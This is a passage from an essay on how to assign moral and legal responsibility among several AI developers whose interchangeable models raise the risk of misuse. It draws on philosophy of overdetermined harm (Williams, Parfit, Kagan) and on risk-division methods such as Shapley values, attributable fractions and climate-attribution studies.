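Withdrawing coal from the market tends to raise its price, which is why the American court thought perfect substitution irrational. Withdrawing model A, however, does not make an open-weight model scarcer, because people can copy the weights freely. Running the model still takes chips, which a rush of new users could make more expensive, but a few hundred attackers would hardly affect the price. A court therefore has less economic reason to doubt perfect substitution between AI models than between coal mines,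 and its doubts have to come from evidence about the attackers.

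## Is it wrong to supply what others would supply anyway?

Many philosophers would dispute Judge Preston's moral argument in the Rocky Hill case that a possible substitute doesn't make a harmful mine acceptable. Philosophers have debated such cases since the 1970s, mostly using invented examples in which the substitute is certain, so that nobody can avoid the moral question by doubting that there would be one.

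### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research, but the older man points out that if George refuses, the laboratory will continue and the job will go to another chemist, who has no scruples and will probably push the research along faster.

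A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good or harm results from them, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Bernard Williams thought many people would doubt that this is right. In his view, utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. If George refuses and the other chemist speeds up the research, George could have prevented that, but he did not make the other man do it.

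George is in much the same position as a developer that keeps competing because a less careful rival would otherwise lead. His refusal would make things worse, so the case involves more than overdetermination. If the other chemist were exactly like George, the research would go the same way whoever did it, and George's choice would affect only who earned the salary. The appeal to personal responsibility would still apply, but it better explains why George might be unable to live with the job than whether taking it would wrong the people the weapons might kill.

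A utilitarian can also find reasons to refuse. Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, observed that people who act independently help reduce social pressure on everyone else and make it easier to question the powerful. Bernard Williams accepted that setting an example can matter, depending on how public the act is and who does it, but thought George was too obscure for his example to matter. A company whose releases make headlines can influence others much more than George could.

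### Two people who shoot at once

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) gives an influential account of overdetermined harm. X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Parfit accepts a comparative view of harm, on which neither X nor Y harms the man because he would have died anyway. If an act could be wrong only because of its own effects, neither would have acted wrongly, which Parfit considers absurd.

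He keeps his definition of harm and adds the principle that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. X and Y together kill the victim, so both act wrongly.

The principle needs a limit on who belongs to the group. The victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with the shooting. The poetry chatbot raised the same problem when the but-for test was applied to groups. Parfit defines the people who together do the harm as the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. X and Y could have prevented the death without Astaire, so he is not in the group.

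In the three-model example, the smallest group is all three developers, because if any two withdrew their models, the attacker could use the third. All three act wrongly by offering the models, but the chatbot's developer does not.

The result is the same if the attacker uses only A. B and C are not causes of that attack under the NESS test, but preventing it would still have required all three developers to act differently. Parfit accepts this kind of result in another case, where X poisons the victim, Y kills him before the poison takes effect, and Parfit counts both in the group. His principle is therefore more useful for judging the decision to release a model than for deciding who owes damages after a particular attack.

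The smallest-group condition also has an awkward consequence when developers follow one another. Suppose B and C were released only because A was. If A's developer had held back, there would have been no attack, so A's developer alone is the smallest group and the other two are not in it. Parfit welcomes a similar result in a case where X has fatally poisoned someone and Y then kills that person because it is the only way to save someone else's life. But the condition also excludes developers who followed A for profit, who had no such good reason to act.

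### Harm in tiny pieces

Philosophers often discuss overdetermination alongside harms to which many people each contribute a tiny amount. In Glover's example, a hundred bandits raid a village where each of a hundred people has a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, but the whole village goes hungry. In Parfit's version, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that slightly increases the current to all of a thousand victims. No torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, but together they cause severe pain. Parfit holds that each acts just as wrongly as if he alone had inflicted severe pain on one victim.

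Kagan (2011) denies in *Do I Make a Difference?* that such a case is possible. A victim who reports no pain when the machine is off and agony when it is fully on must change his answer somewhere in between, so at least one button press changes how he feels.

Whoever is right, the torturers are a poor guide to the three models. Each torturer adds some current, but a second, equally capable model adds no risk, not even an imperceptible amount. Parfit's specific principle for the torturers also assumes that the victims suffer most if everyone takes part. Three interchangeable models do no more harm than one, so Parfit needs his broader principle about sets of acts to condemn all three developers.

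### More suppliers than an attacker needs

Sometimes there is no single smallest group. In one of Parfit's examples, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform would be heavy enough to raise the lift that saves them. Five people stand on it. The miners would have died if any two of the five had stayed away, so each of the ten possible pairs is a smallest group.

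The same thing happens with harm when an attacker needs more than one model but has access to more than they need. In general, if any *m* of *n* suppliers are enough, *n* − *m* + 1 of them must act differently to prevent the outcome.

| Case | How many must act differently | Number of smallest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, any one is enough | 3 | 1 |
| Ten models, any one is enough | 10 | 1 |
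| Three models, any two are enough | 2 | 3 |
| Five asbestos mines, any two are enough | 4 | 5 |
| Five rescuers, any four are enough | 2 | 10 |

When one model is enough, extra suppliers make the group larger. In the last three rows, the condition doesn't pick out a single group. A simple fix is to include everyone who belongs to at least one of the smallest groups. That covers all three developers and all five mines, and still leaves out Fred Astaire.

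Parfit imagined a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart, which will carry it to a thousand thirsty men in the desert. Another person arrives with a pint, but the cart is full, so adding it would only make a pint overflow. Parfit says this person has no moral reason to contribute, because the group would become too large, meaning that one or more of its members could have stayed out without reducing the benefit.

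He states this rule only for benefits. Applied to harm, it would excuse C's developer, since A and B already supply attackers with everything they need. But it would also excuse X and Y if each knew that the other was about to shoot, because neither could have saved the victim by holding fire alone. So either the rule doesn't apply to harm, for reasons that still need explaining, or two people can knowingly shoot a man dead without either of them acting wrongly.

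### When the group acts wrongly but its members do not

A few years later Parfit moved some way towards the second answer. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that his appeal to what people do together had been a mistake. Drawing on the philosopher Frank Jackson, he now thought that X and Y together acted wrongly although neither did so individually. These claims are consistent because a group can have properties that its members lack. For example, several people may each be weak but strong together. X and Y together could have let the victim live, though neither could have done so alone.

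This verdict is about what Parfit calls objective wrongness, which depends on all the facts, including those the person didn't know. Blame depends on what the person had reason to believe. If X and Y each shot without knowing about the other, each expected to kill the victim and both deserve blame. If they agreed to shoot, each made the other's shot more likely, so making the agreement was wrong. If there was even a slight chance that the other wouldn't shoot, each should have held fire, since that might have saved the victim and could not have made things worse. The case is difficult when they have no agreement and each is certain that the other will shoot. Parfit can then look only at their motives.

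C's developer is close to that position if it can see unguarded copies of A and B online. A developer also gives something up by holding back. Parfit notes that this changes the problem, because a sacrifice that achieves nothing makes the outcome slightly worse. A slight chance that the others will also hold back may then not be enough to justify the sacrifice.

He also doubted that it could matter morally whether someone adds to harm done by other people or by nature. In his example, a torturer's nephew turns up the current on machines already half on, either because other torturers switched them on or because lightning caused a short circuit. The victims feel the same pain in both cases. Under the 1984 principle, by contrast, C's developer may act wrongly if attackers could have used A and B instead, but not if they could have found the same help in a public library.

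Jackson's view captures the important fact that the three developers together have an option that none of them has alone, but it gives them little guidance. Kagan points out that a person is only a member of the group, and it is unclear how the group's duty should affect that person's decision. If each developer can accept that "we" are acting wrongly and carry on as before, the verdict doesn't affect what any of them does.

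### The chance of making the difference

Kagan's own solution relies on expected effects. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Most purchases make no difference to how many chickens suffer on factory farms. But a shopper who doesn't know how many the butcher will sell that day has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. On average, buying one chicken therefore causes one more to suffer, which Kagan takes to be enough to condemn the purchase.

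This assumes that sales are as likely to end on a multiple of 25 as on any other number. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, gives an example in which such an assumption fails badly. Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month if he sold more than 18,000. A calculation like Kagan's would suggest that buying one shirt leads him to print about one more. But his sales are so far below the threshold that one purchase has practically no chance of changing how many he prints.

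With three equal models, one supplier is enough to cross the threshold, and the market already has three. Together the models add 9 percentage points to the yearly risk, an average of 3 each. But A changes the risk only if attackers can use neither B nor C. If B and C each have an independent 1% chance of being unavailable, the chance that both are unavailable is 1 in 10,000, so A adds an expected 0.0009 percentage points. If B is an open-weight model that attackers have already downloaded, A adds nothing.

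Kagan imagines a shopper who gets a phone call proving that the butcher will sell exactly 66 other chickens that day, so a 67th sale won't trigger another order. He accepts that a consequentialist then has no objection to the shopper buying a chicken, apart from any influence on other shoppers. C's developer can often get equivalent information by checking what is available to download.

Before the models are released, however, a developer that judges by expected effects may have to keep expensive safeguards even if its rivals probably won't keep theirs. In the game among the three developers, A's developer counted only its own losses, so it kept its $100 million safeguards only if there was at least a 56% chance that both rivals would keep theirs. Suppose it counted everyone's losses instead, and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Avoiding nine percentage points of risk would then be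 worth $90 billion, so the safeguards would be worthwhile if the chance that both rivals keep theirs were more than 1 in 900. If the rivals decide independently and are equally likely to keep their safeguards, each needs to be only about 3% likely to do so.

A developer that cared equally about everyone would therefore keep its safeguards even if it strongly expected its rivals to drop theirs. The argument weakens as the number of rivals grows. With nine rivals, it holds only if each is at least about 47% likely to keep its safeguards.

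Reasoning from expected effects also works easily when the substitutes are imperfect. In the example of 1,000 attempts, one expected harm a year depends on A's model, so A's developer has an ordinary moral reason to prevent it, even without a theory of group wrongdoing.

### Helping and taking part

Kagan's approach assumes that an act can matter to an outcome only if it might change it. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, rejects this assumption. While the water cart is still filling, someone who adds a pint can help to relieve the men's thirst, even if one pint makes no difference to how any of them feels. Some causal contributions are superfluous and so don't help. Roughly, an act can help if, at the time, the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way.

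On this account, releasing the first capable model helps put the capability in attackers' hands, even if others will probably follow. Once unguarded copies of A and B are everywhere, a lack of suppliers can no longer keep the capability from attackers. C is then superfluous, like the pint that overflows. Nefsky's account is therefore most useful against early suppliers and gives late ones much the same excuse as Kagan does. Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* challenges the account more generally, on the grounds that if things would turn out the same without someone's help, it is not obvious why that person has a reason to help.

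The philosopher Christopher Kutz bases complicity on intention. Nefsky (2023) explains his view in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*: people who intentionally do their part in a joint project share authorship of its results. This view fits George well, because he would be doing his part in the laboratory's work no matter how easily it could have replaced him. It fits the three developers poorly, because they are rivals and none of them intends to take part in an attack. It would fit them better if they agreed to drop their safeguards together.

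Nefsky doubts that such an intention can explain why anyone should add a pint to the cart. If the pint is useless, adding it hardly seems like doing one's part to relieve thirst. If adding it counts because it expresses solidarity, a person could instead hold up a supportive banner and keep the water. Objecting to a release because of what it expresses has a similar weakness, since the developer could publish a statement of concern along with the weights.

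The philosophers Wieland and van Oeveren drop the requirement of intention. On their view, it is enough to add to whatever causes the harm, provided that enough others add to it too. C's developer would meet this condition, because C adds to the supply of unguarded models. Nefsky replies with the example of a vending machine that charges four dollars for a granola bar and gives no change. Ten dollars buys two bars, so the last two dollars buy nothing. Adding to the total does not seem morally important when the addition is plainly useless.

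Rights offer a more promising explanation of why the shooters act wrongly. Budolfson observes that someone who joins a group assault violates the victim's rights even if the outcome would have been the same. On this view, X and Y each act wrongly by shooting a man, whether or not either makes a difference. A developer does not attack anyone, and most of its users mean no harm. But if developers owe the public a duty to take reasonable precautions, a developer that leaves one out fails in that duty whatever its rivals offer. It is hard to say whether a precaution is still reasonable once it no longer protects anybody.

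### If the supplier really is replaceable

The most permissive answer is that it is not wrong to supply something that others really would supply anyway. The philosophers Barry and Øverland examine this view in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions* through a story about Robinson, who lives on a small island in a lake. Tom digs up his garden to extract some valuables and shovels the waste into the lake. Fifty other people also shovel waste into it, and the water rises and drowns Robinson. Tom knows that the waste from the other fifty is enough to drown Robinson without his.

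A skeptic would say that Tom did nothing wrong because, in Jackson's words, "the morality of an action depends on the difference it makes". People may feel uneasy about this only because they associate dumping waste with the harm it usually does, or because they doubt that anyone could be sure of making no difference. The way we judge good deeds supports the skeptic. In Parfit's example, a rescuer can save either one person's life or another person's arm. If somebody else will certainly save the life, the rescuer should save the arm, and it would be odd to insist on saving the life just to be the one who did it.

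Barry and Øverland identify a problem for skepticism, though they do not try to disprove it. If a third party could still protect Robinson by imposing a significant burden on each of the 51 people, doing so seems permissible, even if the burden is much greater than anyone could fairly impose on a bystander who had dumped nothing. This difference is hard to explain if none of the 51 had a duty to avoid harming him. Similarly, most people would think it fairer to charge the three developers for a system that detects attacks than to charge the maker of a poetry chatbot.

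The skeptic could reply that a group can owe something even if none of its members has acted wrongly. That seems partly right, and it makes the permissive answer easier to accept for a developer that releases an equally capable model when unguarded copies of others are already widely available. But the developer has to be right that every attacker can switch to another model and that its release won't influence what anyone else does. Tom knows both of these things in the story, but real developers don't have that knowledge.

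### What a replaceable supplier still owes

Even a developer whose withdrawal would change nothing might be able to persuade its rivals to act. Parfit argued in 1984 that people who do the best they can alone have not necessarily done what they ought. He thought they should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and whether they could persuade it to do so. If A's developer has a 5% chance of getting all three to keep their safeguards, trying reduces the yearly risk by an expected 0.45 percentage points. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, that reduction is worth $4.5 billion.

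Parfit suggests a conditional agreement, in which each party promises to act if all the others make the same promise, so no developer has to go first. He warns that unanimity is hard to achieve in large groups, but here only three developers would have to agree. Timing is a bigger problem, because developers can't recall open weights once they release them. They would have to reach an agreement before the next, more capable model comes out.

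A developer that thinks it is replaceable also has to find out whether it is. Parfit judges people by what they have reason to believe, so a convenient guess about a rival's model is not good enough. Bernard Williams left open how much research people must do into what they could prevent, but they should surely do a lot when a mistake could kill many people. There is also a good case for publishing the results, because the public bears the risk if the developer is wrong, and other developers need the information before they can agree on anything.

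What should happen to the money is less clear. Barry and Øverland ask what people like Tom should do with the benefits of their conduct, separately from whether they owe compensation. If A's developer drops its safeguards because they protect nobody, it saves $100 million a year. Keeping the money makes its argument look self-serving, even if the argument is correct. It could instead spend the money on defenses that work whichever model an attacker uses, for example by helping hospitals secure their networks. George has a better claim to his salary, since his family needs it and his presence slows the research.

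Barry and Øverland note that people typically owe compensation when they harm innocent bystanders, even if they were justified in doing so. A developer could therefore owe something to a hospital that an attacker used A to shut down, even if it was entitled to release A. If the developer were excused because the hospital would have been no better off without A, then B's and C's developers could have used the same defense had the attacker chosen their models. The hospital would then get nothing from any of the companies that together raised the risk.

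Parfit's objection to dividing credit equally is a good reason not to use shares when deciding what to do, but it doesn't show that people who have already caused damage together can't share the cost of repairing it. In another version of the mine rescue, four people are enough to save the hundred miners, and a fifth could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If each of the five counted a fifth of the hundred lives as their own work, the fifth rescuer would stay for a share of twenty, and ten people would die needlessly. Blame, unlike the cost of repair, has no fixed total to divide. As Parfit wrote in 1988, two murderers do not each deserve half the blame that one acting alone would.

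## How can a shared risk be divided among suppliers?

If a court orders several developers to jointly compensate a hospital, or a government charges them all for a system that detects attacks, somebody has to decide how much each developer pays. Equal shares are the obvious answer if the models are identical. If the models differ, the available methods give very different results.

Suppose models A and B are equally capable, but C is weaker. The yearly chance of catastrophe is 1% with none of these models, 4% with C alone, and 10% with any set that includes A or B. A or B alone therefore adds 9 percentage points, C alone adds 3, and all three together add 9.

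### Five ways to divide nine points

The leave-one-out measure, a numerical version of the but-for test, is how much total risk would fall if only one supplier were removed. Attackers would still have B if A were removed, A if B were removed, and both if C were removed. Each developer therefore scores zero, and the measure gives no basis for dividing the risk among them.

Measuring the risk each model would add if it were the only one gives 9 for A, 9 for B and 3 for C. These figures total 21, more than twice the actual increase. They could be scaled down to about 3.9, 3.9 and 1.3, but the only reason to do so is to make them add up to the actual increase.

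A third method assigns each model the risk it added when it was released. If A came first, its developer is responsible for all 9 points. If C came first, followed by A and then B, C's developer is responsible for 3 points, A's for 6 and B's for none. This accurately describes how the risk rose, but B's developer is assigned no responsibility for a model as dangerous as A, even if it released B only a week after A and most attackers now use B.

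Dividing the risk by share of harmful use avoids that problem. If attackers use A for 60% of their harmful requests, B for 30% and C for 10%, the developers' shares of the risk are 5.4, 2.7 and 0.9 points. Courts do something similar when they divide liability by market share. But this method treats every harmful request alike, even though an answer from C is less likely to lead to a catastrophe than one from A.

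The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953. A supplier's Shapley value is the risk it adds when it arrives, averaged over every order in which the suppliers could have arrived. Three suppliers can arrive in six orders.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 9 | 0 |
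| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The same calculation works for any number of suppliers. Let v(S) be the risk that a set of suppliers S adds, s the number of suppliers in the set, and n the number in total. Supplier i's Shapley value is the sum, over every set S that includes i, of:

[(n − s)! × (s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which the other members of S arrive first and i arrives next. For A, the sum adds 1/3 × 9 for arriving first, 1/6 × 0 for arriving after B alone, 1/6 × 6 for arriving after C alone, and 1/3 × 0 for arriving last.

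This example allows a shortcut because the total risk depends only on the best model available. All three models can supply the first 3 points of risk, so each developer's share of those is 1 point. Only A and B can supply the other 6, so their developers take 3 more each. Economists divide the cost of a runway among airlines in the same way. All the airlines share the cost of the length that the smallest planes need, and only those with larger planes pay for the rest.

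The five methods compare as follows.

| Method | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each as if it were alone | 9 | 9 | 3 | 21 |
| Order of arrival (C, then A, then B) | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Share of harmful use | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |

### The rules behind the Shapley value

According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), the Shapley value was originally a way to divide a surplus fairly among the people who produced it together. Ferey and Dehez (2016) apply it to damages in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*. They point out that the but-for test measures only what each wrongdoer added to the full group. The Shapley value also counts what each would have added to every smaller group, so a wrongdoer can have a positive share without having been necessary for the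 harm.

In one example, three firms poison a salmon pond. The fish die once the water contains 75 units of a chemical. Firm 1 released 50 units and the other two released 30 each. Without firm 1, the fish would have survived, because the others released only 60 units together. If either of the other two had released nothing, the fish would still have died. Under the but-for test, firm 1 would pay for everything. Under the Shapley value, it would pay two thirds and the others one sixth each.

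Ferey and Dehez also describe a bridge that collapses under 16 units of weight. A train weighs 10 units, and three people have separately left loads of 6, 3 and 3 on the bridge. The heaviest load was sufficient to make the bridge collapse under the train, but it was not necessary, because the two lighter loads together were also sufficient. The Shapley value again gives shares of two thirds, one sixth and one sixth. It therefore doesn't distinguish a cause that was necessary but not sufficient from one that was sufficient but not necessary.

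Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that follows four rules, or axioms:

1. The shares add up to the whole.
2. Anyone who adds nothing to any group pays nothing.
3. Two parties who add the same amount to every group pay the same.
4. If a case combines two separate harms, each party's share of the whole is the sum of its shares of the two.

Ferey and Dehez consider the first three obvious for the law and the fourth harder to interpret. They defend the fourth with a case in which A and B pollute one fish farm while B and C pollute another. If each farm loses $1 million and each pair splits the loss equally, A and C each pay $500,000 and B pays $1 million, whether a court hears the two claims together or separately. Getting the same result either way seems reasonable for money.

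*Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) argues that the Shapley value is the best way to split compensation among companies that fixed prices, partly because the split should not depend on whether sales are measured in tons or liters, as it can with market shares. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* prefers the Shapley value to the NESS test, partly because it accounts for the size of the loss.

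The first and third rules are doubtful ways to assign blame. The first requires a fixed total, and blame, unlike a bill, doesn't have one. The third ignores fault. Suppose thieves stole A's weights despite excellent security, while B's developer published B's weights without testing the model. Both models add the same risk to every group, so the Shapley value assigns each developer 4 points, but most people would blame B's developer more.

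*Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) applies a weighted Shapley value to successive injuries and shows that it matches the Restatement's two steps, which divide damages first by causation and then by responsibility. The weights need care when the suppliers are substitutes. They make some orders of arrival more likely than others, and a party with a larger weight tends to arrive later. Arriving later usually means a larger share when each injury builds on the last, but a later substitute adds nothing, so a larger weight tends to reduce its supplier's share.

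Suppose only A and B share the 9 points, and B's developer was more at fault and has three times the weight of A's. B then arrives second three times out of four. Because the first to arrive is assigned all 9 points, B's developer averages 2.25 points and A's averages 6.75, so the more careless developer gets the smaller share. For the more careless developer to get the larger share, the more careful one must have the larger weight.

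### What happens when someone copies a model

If a fourth model, D, is added and is identical to A, the total increase in risk is still 9 points. All four models can supply the first 3 points, so the runway method assigns each developer 0.75. Only A, B and D can supply the other 6, so their developers are assigned 2 more each. The Shapley values are 2.75 each for A, B and D, and 0.75 for C.

The share of A's developer has fallen from 4 points to 2.75, although it has done nothing differently and its model is no less dangerous. With ten models as capable as A, the developer's share would be below 0.9 points. If the same developer had released D under another name, its combined share would have risen from 4 points to 5.5, although the second release would not have increased the risk either.

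The division depends partly on what counts as a separate supplier. If another company built D from scratch, D is a fourth supplier. If D is a republished copy of A's weights, it makes more sense to treat A and D as one supplier. The pair then has A's original 4 points, perhaps split equally between the two developers, and the shares of B and C don't change.

Another method excludes impossible orders of arrival. A copy can't come before the original, so only 12 of the 24 orders of four models remain. D never adds any risk in these orders, so its developer's share is zero, and the share of A's developer rises to 5.5. The last row of the table instead divides the risk by use, assuming that D takes half of A's malicious users and none from the other models.

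| How to count D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As an independent supplier | 2.75 | 2.75 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Together with A, splitting their share equally | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Only in orders where A comes before D | 5.5 | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| By share of harmful use | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The share assigned to A's developer ranges from 2 to 5.5 points, though the risk stays the same. The second row seems best when D is a plain copy of A, because nobody else's share should depend on how many times people repost A's weights. That row is harder to apply if D's developer trained D partly on A's outputs, since D is then neither a copy nor fully independent.

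### Diseases with several causes

Epidemiologists have a similar problem with attributable fractions. A risk factor's attributable fraction is the proportion of cases that would not occur if that factor were removed and everything else stayed the same, so it is a leave-one-out measure.

*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* discusses a 2017 estimate of the fractions of esophageal cancer deaths attributable to five risk factors: 39.1% for smoking, 31.8% for alcohol, 19.0% for a diet low in fruit, 18.6% for high body mass and 7.3% for chewing tobacco. These add up to 115.8%, even before counting any other cause. As *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* explains, such totals can exceed 100% because a case with several causes counts once under each. For example, a cancer that needed both smoking and alcohol counts under both,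 because removing either would have prevented it.

With interchangeable AI models the error runs the other way, and the leave-one-out figures add up to too little.

*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* handles the excess by listing interactions separately. The five factors acting separately account for 41.9% of deaths, including 16.3% from smoking. Combinations of the factors account for about another 33%, and other causes for 25.4%. This makes the total correct, but anyone billing the tobacco companies would still have to decide how much of the 33% to charge them for.

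Separately calculated shares can also add up to too much when no case has more than one cause. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which two hazards affect different workers. In round numbers, suppose there would be 100 cancers without either hazard, and the first hazard adds 20 and the second adds 60. Together they account for 80 of 180 cases, or about 44%. But the usual formula, applied to each hazard separately, gives 20 out of 120 and 60 out of 160, which add up to about 54%. The sum is too high because each calculation leaves the other hazard's cases out of the total. Anyone comparing developers' separate estimates of their own risk should check for the same mistake.

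*Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) divides the combined fraction by taking the risk factors in a set order. This resembles assigning risk to AI models in the order they arrived. The method suits cases where one factor leads to the next, but model A leads to model B in this way only if B's developer built on A.

### Backup pumps

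Engineers who design safety systems install backup parts, so they often have to judge how much a part matters when another can do its job. Suppose a power station has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the reactor, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 times.

Birnbaum importance, a standard measure, is the chance that a system fails when a part is broken minus the chance that it fails when the part is sure to work. Cooling fails 1% of the time when one of the two pumps is broken and never fails when that pump is sure to work, so the pump's importance is 0.01. The two pumps treated as a single part have an importance of 1, because cooling always fails when both are broken and never fails when both work.

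A pump's score depends on how reliable the other pump is. If the second pump failed half the time, the first would score 0.5. Similarly, A matters more when fewer attackers can switch to B. The score also depends on the measure. Risk achievement worth, which divides the risk with the part broken by the normal risk, gives 100 for the pump that scored 0.01. Neither figure is a share of the risk. An engineer who concluded from the low score that both pumps were unimportant would make the same mistake as three developers who each report a marginal risk of zero.

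### Heatwaves and carbon emissions

Climate scientists have gone furthest in dividing a real harm among named contributors. In 2017, Friederike Otto and colleagues studied a heatwave in Argentina that climate change had made about five times as likely, and estimated how much less likely it would have been without the emissions of one country or region. According to World Weather Attribution's *Assigning historical responsibilities for extreme weather events*, the European Union's emissions since 1850 made the heatwave about 37% more likely and those of the United States about 28%. *Assigning historical responsibility for extreme events* gives a range of 19% to 60% for the European Union.

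These percentages are not shares of the harm. If the 37% is relative to a world without climate change, it is about 9% of the total increase in likelihood. If it is relative to a world with everyone else's emissions, it is about a third. Jan Fuglestvedt, who worked on the study, said the results depended on choices that were "not only scientific but also moral and political".

An older proposal is to divide the harm in proportion to emissions. Callahan and Mankin (2025) describe this method in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*. If warming triples the risk of a flood, warming is responsible for two thirds of the risk, and emitters share two thirds of the damage. A company with 3% of emissions would then owe 2% of the damage. Callahan and Mankin prefer leave-one-out simulations, which run a climate model with and without one company's emissions, because courts often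 ask for but-for causation and because a company's share of the damage may differ from its share of emissions.

One study estimates that extreme heat linked to 111 fossil fuel producers cost the world economy $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020. Removing Chevron's emissions alone would have avoided about $1.98 trillion of losses, with a likely range of $791 billion to $3.6 trillion. The losses avoided by removing each of the five largest emitters separately add up to about $9.4 trillion, close to the roughly $9 trillion avoided by removing all five at once. Removing one emitter at a time, known as leave-one-out, works well here because losses rise almost in proportion to emissions. The risk from interchangeable AI models does not rise in proportion to the number of models, so the method suits them less well.

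The starting date also matters. A company responsible for 5% of the world's emissions since 1850 caused about $4.2 trillion in losses. A 5% share of emissions since 1977, when Exxon made its first successful forecast of global warming, caused $3.3 trillion in losses, and a 5% share since 1990 caused $2.5 trillion. Callahan and Mankin leave the choice of date to courts and policymakers.

The response is less even when the question is whether a particular heatwave would have happened. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates each producer's contribution twice, by removing it from a world with all the others and by adding it to a world with none of them, and averages the two results. With two suppliers, this average is exactly the Shapley value. With more, it leaves out the orders in which a supplier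 is added neither first nor last. In the three-model example it gives 4.5, 4.5 and 1.5, which total 10.5 instead of 9. The heatwave contributions did add up to the total, within the margin of error, for 213 of the 214 events tested.

Climate change made 55 of the 213 heatwaves at least 10,000 times as likely. Emissions from the former Soviet Union, the largest of the 180 producers, were enough alone to do this for 53 heatwaves, and emissions from Elgaugol, the smallest, were enough for 16. Carbon Brief's *Study links world's top oil and gas firms* gives a figure of 51 for Saudi Aramco.

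Most of these heatwaves had more than one sufficient cause in this sense, so the counts can't serve as shares. The counts also make small producers look large. If a heatwave's chance rose from one in a billion before industrialization to 1% now, a company responsible for only a thousandth of the increase still made the heatwave about 10,000 times as likely. Scientific American adds that the estimates for single companies are often very uncertain because the most extreme heatwaves are rare.

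Proportional and leave-one-out shares differ even for the same companies. According to Quilcaille and colleagues, the 14 largest producers account for 30% of all carbon dioxide that people have emitted. But their share of global warming is about 25% in simulations that leave out their emissions, partly because other gases also warm the planet. Their share of the added heat in heatwaves was 32% from 2000 to 2009 and 28% in the following decade. The gap would be much wider for AI models that can replace one another. Model A's developer has a 60% share when risk is divided by use, but its leave-one-out share is zero.

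### The data that AI would need

Climate scientists could divide emissions among fossil fuel producers because production records go back to the 1850s and standard factors convert production into emissions. Dividing the risk from AI models would require, at a minimum, data on each model's release date, capabilities, strength of safeguards, and use by attackers.

Dividing the risk by order of arrival is the easiest method to apply because release dates are mostly public. But the order should depend on when attackers could first use each model, which may be before its release if someone stole the weights.

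Test scores are available for many models, but nobody has a reliable way to turn them into percentage points of yearly risk. The Shapley value depends directly on such figures. If C alone added 6 points instead of 3, its developer's share would double from 1 point to 2. In principle, the method also needs a figure for every combination of models, which means seven figures for three models and 8,191 for the 13 open models in Reflection AI's comparison. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) notes that the Shapley value can be too hard to compute in general, and gives a shortcut for the kind of network it studies. The runway method is another shortcut, but it fails if attackers gain from combining models.

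Safeguards are harder to measure than capabilities, and data on use are the least complete. Open-weight models have the weakest safeguards, and nobody can count the harmful answers they give, so estimates of their share of harmful use would be the least reliable.

The total is uncertain too. The 9 points in the example are invented, and dividing a guessed total precisely doesn't make the shares any less uncertain. A court dividing a known $10 million bill doesn't have this problem, because it needs only the ratio between the shares.

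### Dividing the past and deciding what to do next

Quilcaille and colleagues mention two kinds of life cycle assessment, the study of a product's environmental effects from manufacture to disposal. An attributional assessment divides an existing total among its sources, while a consequential assessment estimates what a change would do. A Shapley value is attributional, so it can help divide a bill but can't be used to predict what will happen if a developer withdraws its model.

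| Who withdraws | Their Shapley values | Actual fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 points | 0 points |
| C | 1 point | 0 points |
| A and B | 8 points | 6 points |
| A, B and C | 9 points | 9 points |

If A's developer thought that withdrawing its model would remove 4 points of risk, it might give up a valuable product without reducing the risk. A higher share could also be mistaken for added risk. If C's developer improved C until it matched A, all three Shapley values would become 3, but the risk would stay at 10%. The upgrade would not make anyone less safe at the time, although it could matter a great deal if A and B later became unavailable.

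Decisions should be based on the marginal risk of the action, including any effect on what other developers do. That risk can change quickly. C has the smallest share, so a regulator that went by shares would deal with it last. But once A and B had been withdrawn, withdrawing C would remove all 3 remaining points.

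## Which rules give each supplier a reason to take care?

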